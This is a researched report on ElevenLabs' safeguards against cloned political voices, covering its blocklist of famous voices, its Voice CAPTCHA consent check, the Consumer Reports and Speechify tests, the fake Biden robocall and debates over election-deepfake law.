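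### A longer list and more moderation, late 2024

ElevenLabs said that by the November election the list had grown to "hundreds of candidates, elected officials, other political figures, and celebrities". The February plan had covered only people running to lead a country. The longer list probably included some of the politicians whose voices the researchers had cloned in May, but the company gave no names, so outsiders can't check without trying to clone the voices themselves.

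A list of hundreds of voices is still small for this purpose. The two main American parties alone run roughly 800 candidates for the House of Representatives, and GZERO Media counted elections in 64 countries in 2024. A list of that size has to favour famous people, which is reasonable if the worry is another fake call from a president. But a call faking a county official's voice to announce a change of polling place might fool a larger share of its listeners, because they are less likely to know what the official sounds like.

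The update's other measures did not depend on the list. ElevenLabs had built a classifier to identify political content, which it used alongside automated moderation and human reviewers. This addressed the gap that the European trials had exposed, since software that analyses the script can flag a message about voting in anyone's voice. The company also hired outside threat-intelligence teams to look for organised attempts to disrupt elections, and set up channels for sharing information with governments and other companies. At sign-up, it used contact and payment details to block accounts linked to fraud or to what it called "high-risk geographies".

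In principle, the software should now have rejected Biden's voice. If it had failed to, the classifier might have flagged the robocall's script about saving votes for November. ElevenLabs also monitored attempts to use blocked voices and could punish users who kept trying. But the company did not publish how many uploads it had blocked, how many accounts it had banned or how often the classifier was wrong.

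### The 2026 elections and Brazil

ElevenLabs published its next election statement, *Strengthening and protecting elections*, on 24 July 2026 and updated it on 5 October. In the summer version, No-Go Voices covered "high-risk individuals", including public officials, candidates, celebrities and other widely recognised figures. The company wrote that it adds to the list in response to current events, user reports, outside intelligence and new election cycles. It no longer gave even a rough number of names.

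The statement also covered Voice CAPTCHA, which compares a sample with a live recording of the user, and automated systems that can block some content before the service generates any audio. The company said these systems screen for content such as child sexual abuse material, hate speech, and scams and fraud. It did not mention the political classifier of 2024, but the examples were not a complete list, so the classifier may well still be in use.

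The main development was an agreement with Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs the country's elections. The court had already set its own rules on AI for the general elections due in October 2026. On 2 March it banned posting certain AI-modified content in the 72 hours before the vote and the 24 hours after it, as Richter (2026) reported in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*. Those rules bind candidates and parties, but an agreement with ElevenLabs could reach people outside the campaigns if they used its software.

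ElevenLabs joined the court's programme against disinformation in July, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TeleSíntese's *TSE inclui OpenAI, Anthropic e ElevenLabs em programa de combate à desinformação* (2026). Its separate agreement with the court covered monitoring attempted fraud, checking suspicious audio and improving access for voters, according to Terra's *Eleições 2026* (2026). The court's announcement, TSE's *Eleições 2026* (2026), adds that the partners planned a list of "forbidden voices" of candidates and electoral authorities.

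Including electoral authorities was sensible because a forger who wants to keep people from voting does not need a candidate's voice. False news of a delay or a closed polling station might be more convincing in an election official's voice. The agreement also gave a public body a role in a safeguard that ElevenLabs had previously run alone. The company called the agreement its first such partnership with a national electoral authority.

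In Brazil, ElevenLabs also supplied the speech software for the court's Electoral Assistant, so that citizens could ask questions aloud on its website, app and WhatsApp channels. The company promised to train members of Comprova, a coalition of 42 Brazilian media organisations that checks facts, to use the AI Speech Classifier, which is unreliable on audio from ElevenLabs' newer voice models.

No information has been found on how many Brazilian voices the company blocked, or on whether anyone used its software to make a convincing fake of a listed candidate. No independent test of No-Go Voices since May 2024 has been found either. ElevenLabs announced a research partnership on voice safety with the UK government in February 2026 that might produce one, but no published test from it has been found.

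Researchers have continued to test image generators. At the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, repeated their spring test of six generators and found that only one company had made real improvements to its safeguards. That result can't be applied to voices, but it suggests that safeguards don't necessarily improve with time, and the only systematic outside test of ElevenLabs' block is now two and a half years old.

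## Consent checks and the dispute over self-policing, 2025 and 2026

No-Go Voices protects only the people on its list, while a consent check can protect anyone because it compares the uploaded recording with the voice of a person speaking at that moment. ElevenLabs has had such a check, Voice CAPTCHA, since 2023. Yet in March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, announced that it had cloned an employee's voice on ElevenLabs without having to pass one. The result strengthened the case against letting voice-cloning companies write and enforce their own rules.

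### How a consent check differs from a block

A consent check also avoids the growth in false matches that comes with a longer list, because it makes only one comparison, between the sample and the voice of the person at the microphone. If the software wrongly matches two different voices once in 10,000 comparisons (the invented rate used earlier for the list), a stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing as the speaker. That chance is the same whether the speaker is a county official or a president, and it doesn't rise with the number of people the system protects.

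The check burdens honest users. Someone with a cold or a poor microphone may fail it. A studio that has an actor's written permission must still get the actor to read the prompt aloud. People who have lost the ability to speak can't do so, and ElevenLabs counts restoring their voices among the main benefits of its technology. A company that required the check for every clone would need staff to handle such cases.

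Reading out an arbitrary sentence proves only that the speaker is present, not that the speaker agrees to be cloned. Descript, an audio-editing company, has the speaker record a specific consent statement. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposed a "voice consent gate" for cloning software and supplied sample code. None of these methods controls what the cloned voice is later used to say.

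### How Voice CAPTCHA works

Within days of the 4chan clips in early 2023, ElevenLabs was considering identity checks and manual review of clones, according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023). The check it eventually built came with the public release of Professional Voice Cloning, its higher-quality product. The release announcement, ElevenLabs' *Create a Perfect Digital Copy of Your Voice*, is undated, but its references to other products and to a promised July release point to the summer of 2023. It describes the check as follows:

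1. The user uploads at least 30 minutes of speech.
2. The website displays a short text, and the user has 10 seconds to read it aloud.
3. The software compares the voice in this new recording with the voice in the uploaded speech.
4. If they match, ElevenLabs trains the clone. If they don't, the user has four more attempts.
5. A user who fails every attempt has to ask the company to verify the voice manually.

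ElevenLabs has since relaxed the last step. Users who run out of attempts can now wait 24 hours and try again, or ask support staff to clear the failures, according to ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice Clone (PVC)?*. The company also says it generates a new script each time, which makes it harder to pass with an old recording of the person.

The check was in place about six months before the robocall, but it did not stop Carpenter because he almost certainly did not use the product that required it. The price he remembered and his quick turnaround both suggest that he used the cheaper product, Instant Voice Cloning.

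ElevenLabs still treats its two cloning products differently. The details below come from its guide *Instant Voice Cloning*, as it stood in late November 2026, and its undated sales page *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes*.

| | Instant Voice Cloning | Professional Voice Cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended audio | 1 to 2 minutes (minimum 10 seconds) | 30 minutes to 3 hours |
| Cheapest paid plan | $5 a month | $22 a month |
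| Waiting time | Seconds | Usually a few hours |
| Proof of consent | User confirms having the right and consent | Voice CAPTCHA |

The stricter check therefore protects the slower and more expensive product. A forger will usually prefer the instant one, since a minute of a stranger's speech is much easier to find than half an hour of clean audio. ElevenLabs has not explained why the checks differ. On its *Safety* page, the company says that it wants to "maximize friction for bad actors" while keeping the service seamless for legitimate users. Requiring a live recording for the instant product, which the company sells on speed, would slow down every honest customer.

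Some instant clones now appear to face an extra check. In August 2025 Toksta's *ElevenLabs AI*, a summary of Reddit threads, listed complaints about new verification requirements for instant cloning, especially of other people's voices. In January 2026 Sync, a company that builds on ElevenLabs' software, told its customers about an error message that a voice "requires verification" (*Why am I getting "The voice may violate ElevenLabs Terms of Service"*). A reseller's technical documentation, *ElevenLabs Instant Voice Cloning*, includes a "requires_verification" field in the response to a cloning request. The most likely explanation is that ElevenLabs holds back suspicious instant clones until the user proves a right to the voice. ElevenLabs' own guide doesn't mention this, so outsiders can't tell what triggers the check or how often it happens.

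### The Consumer Reports test

Consumer Reports chose six companies whose voice-cloning tools were free or cheap and whose safeguards varied. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice with each company's tool, using publicly available audio, and easily succeeded with four of the six. Brookman (2025) described the test to a US Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman*, two months after Consumer Reports published it.

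ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo had no technical way to confirm that the speaker had agreed. They relied on self-attestation, in which users tick a box or make a similar statement that they have the legal right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI first required someone to speak a particular phrase, which made misuse harder but not impossible. NBC Miami described only Descript's safeguard as even "somewhat effective".

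Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'* reported that ElevenLabs' reply listed customer screening, Voice CAPTCHA and No-Go Voices among its safeguards. The reply and the finding can both be true. The researchers paid ElevenLabs $5, the price of a plan that includes instant but not professional cloning, so they very probably used the product without the CAPTCHA. No-Go Voices did not apply either, because the cloned voice belonged to a Consumer Reports employee rather than a famous politician. Customer screening meant collecting contact and payment details, which identify the user but provide no evidence about the speaker.

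The reply accurately described the company's safeguards but did not address the complaint. A stranger could still pay $5, tick a box and copy a private person's voice. The test tried only one voice per product, so it can't show how often people abuse these tools, but one successful clone is enough to show that a company doesn't ask for proof of consent.

ElevenLabs did better on some of Consumer Reports' other recommendations. The group wanted companies to take credit card details, watermark their audio, offer a detection tool, block the voices of influential people and prevent the use of phrases common in scams. ElevenLabs already offered a detection tool and blocked the voices of influential people, and it added a watermark in 2026. It had also said in late 2024 that everyone who used its cloning tools had to provide payment information.

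ElevenLabs may have weakened that last safeguard. On its sales page, the company advertises instant cloning on its free plan with "no credit card required". A comparison chart further down lists the "Starter+" licence for instant cloning, so the free offer may be more limited than it looks. If the free plan does include instant cloning without a card, the company has reversed the main change it made after the 4chan clips, and a user like Carpenter could now make a clone without leaving a card number.

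### Whom the law reached over the robocall

On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts robocalls made without the recipient's consent. This gave regulators and state attorneys general a direct route to enforcement, according to *ElevenLabs risk of platform bans*, a note from the investment-research firm Sacra. The ruling probably mattered less for the fake Biden call than for later ones, because the Act also covers prerecorded voices and this message was a recording.

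The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under its rules against false caller ID because the calls had displayed Kathy Sullivan's number. It could have brought much the same case if he had not used a cloned voice. Lingo Telecom, the carrier, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million to settle the FCC's case over its failure to check the caller ID information properly.

A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer on every criminal charge. His lawyers had argued that the state's laws did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary and Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. The League of Women Voters and several New Hampshire voters also sued Kramer and the companies that had carried or placed the calls.

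None of these actions named ElevenLabs as a defendant. The FCC enforced rules about phone calls, and ElevenLabs had not made any. A case against the company would have had to be based on how it designed or sold its product.

### The case for binding standards

The Center for Countering Digital Hate wants binding standards for the industry because nobody holds companies to account when they break voluntary promises. Twenty technology companies, including ElevenLabs, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made such a promise at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, in an accord to work against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They agreed to develop detection methods, assess their models, share what they learned and be open about their policies. The accord did not require them to block or remove every deceptive fake, and it included no penalty for companies that did too little.

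When the Center tested ElevenLabs three months later, the tool still cloned European politicians' voices. The accord's wording left each company so much discretion that this may not have broken it. That is a fair objection to the accord, but not proof that self-policing achieves nothing. ElevenLabs began blocking Biden's voice within weeks of the robocall, faster than a legislature usually acts, and the most heavily used rivals had no comparable block.

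If a binding rule had required every commercial service to verify the speaker's consent, Carpenter would have failed the check at ElevenLabs and at the next site he tried. This is the main advantage of a common standard over self-policing by one company. A rule that only required services to label or trace audio would have helped investigators after the calls, but it would not have prevented the cloning.

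Open-source software limits what any such rule can do, because anyone who runs a cloning program on their own computer can delete the consent check from its code. But some people who think a job is legitimate, as Carpenter says he did, would not bother to install and learn other software, particularly after a website had told them they needed the speaker's permission. A consent check would do much less to stop an experienced fraudster.

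### ElevenLabs' case for layers, and for punishing users

ElevenLabs argues that overlapping safeguards can catch what any one of them misses. Blocks and screening are meant to prevent fakes, while moderation, tracing and bans deal with those that get through. On its safety page, the company concedes that no system is perfect and that its own may sometimes stop honest users or let malicious ones through.

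The argument is sound if the layers overlap. An ordinary person's name is not on the list, and under the guide an instant clone needs no CAPTCHA. The remaining safeguards are text moderation, whatever account details the company holds, and perhaps a check if something looks suspicious. A president's voice has more protection now, but in January 2024 the only layer that worked against Carpenter was tracing, which came after the vote.

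In July 2024, ElevenLabs also announced its support for the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bipartisan Senate bill. The company said the bill would hold to account "bad actors who use AI in campaign ads to deceive voters". The bill targets people who knowingly distribute deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates, and it would not require companies like ElevenLabs to check consent.

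The bill would not have prevented the clone. It might have given Kramer a reason to hesitate, but he went ahead despite existing laws on voter suppression and false caller ID. The Senate Rules Committee approved the bill in May 2024, but Congress did not pass it before its term ended. Senators reintroduced it in 2025, and its progress since then is unclear.

A software company has an obvious interest in a law aimed at its users, though that doesn't make its preference wrong. Kramer planned the robocall and bears more of the blame than the maker of a general-purpose tool. But penalties for him and safeguards at ElevenLabs serve different purposes, so support for one is a weak argument against requiring the other.

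### Punishing deception, whatever the tool

Some critics of AI laws would leave the technology out of the statute altogether. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) argue in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that forgers can evade a narrow definition of AI by switching tools, while a broad definition may cover ordinary photo editing. They add that American courts are suspicious of laws against false political speech because the First Amendment generally protects even lies.

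Recent cases support the constitutional point. By the 2026 midterms, 31 states had passed laws on election deepfakes. California's AB 2839 covered "materially deceptive" digital content for months around an election and let almost anyone who received such content sue. A federal court blocked the law in 2024 and struck it down permanently in 2025, partly because it covered parody and satire. A court also struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026.

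Texas passed a much narrower law in 2019, which remains in force, though it has not faced the same kind of challenge. It applies only to fabricated videos distributed within 30 days of an election with intent to deceive and to harm a candidate or influence the result. The robocall came two days before a vote, but it was audio, so an identical law in New Hampshire would not have covered it. This supports the paper's criticism of laws tied to a particular technology.

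They would instead ban specific deceptions shortly before a vote, such as impersonating a candidate or lying about when, where or how to vote. Prosecutors would have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false and meant to deceive voters or keep them from voting. The ban would apply equally to a cloned voice and a hired actor, and would focus mainly on campaigns, committees and paid consultants.

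This approach would be hard to apply to the robocall. The jury acquitted Kramer even though New Hampshire already had laws against voter suppression and impersonating candidates. Better drafting could remove the argument about whether Biden was a candidate. A precise ban that covered advice to "save your vote" would be harder to write, because that advice misleads people about the consequences of voting without giving a wrong date or place. Kramer's claim that he was issuing a warning would also make intent harder to prove. Such a law can be enforced only after someone has made the fake, although the threat of prosecution may deter some callers.

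### Using consumer law against the companies

The Consumer Reports summary *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* says that voice-cloning products with minimal safeguards may breach existing consumer protection law. Grace Gedye, the policy analyst who wrote the assessment, pointed to state laws and to Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Claburn reported for The Register that she accepted that open-source cloning software complicates matters but still thought it worthwhile to push American companies to do better.

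The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, developed this theory in July 2026 in a complaint about Speechify, a different company. Its *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared, asks the FTC and state attorneys general to act. Two and a half years after the New Hampshire robocall, the federation's testers used Speechify Studio, a mainstream paid product, to clone Biden's voice from a speech and make the clone repeat the robocall's message.

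The FTC considers a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Voice cloning fits the second condition well, since its victims may never have used the service. The complaint also alleges deception, on the ground that Speechify asked users to read a script but did not check whether they had. A company can mislead people by advertising a safeguard that does not work.

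Speechify might invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The complaint argues that Speechify does more than host the audio because it generates it. A court could disagree, because the user supplies both the voice sample and the words.

The same theory would be harder to use against ElevenLabs, which blocks famous voices, screens some content and can trace its clips. The company is again most vulnerable over its instant product. On its sales page, ElevenLabs tells customers that Voice CAPTCHA "prevents unauthorized cloning", but another answer on the page mentions the requirement only for professional clones. In January 2024, a credible threat of enforcement might have pushed the company to require the check for both products, which would have stopped Carpenter. A case brought after the robocall could only have changed how the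 company treated later customers.

On 23 September 2026, eight weeks after the complaint, Speechify began requiring developers who clone a voice through its programming interface to submit a recording of the speaker reading a phrase that Speechify issues. The software checks both the words and the voice. Previously, developers only had to send the speaker's name and email address as evidence of consent. In *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, Speechify called cloning without such a check "a safety liability" and gave developers less than its usual 12 months to adapt. It did not link the change to the complaint, and the new rule may not apply to the Studio app that the testers used. For clones made through the developer interface, Speechify now requires more proof of consent than ElevenLabs' guide does for an instant clone.
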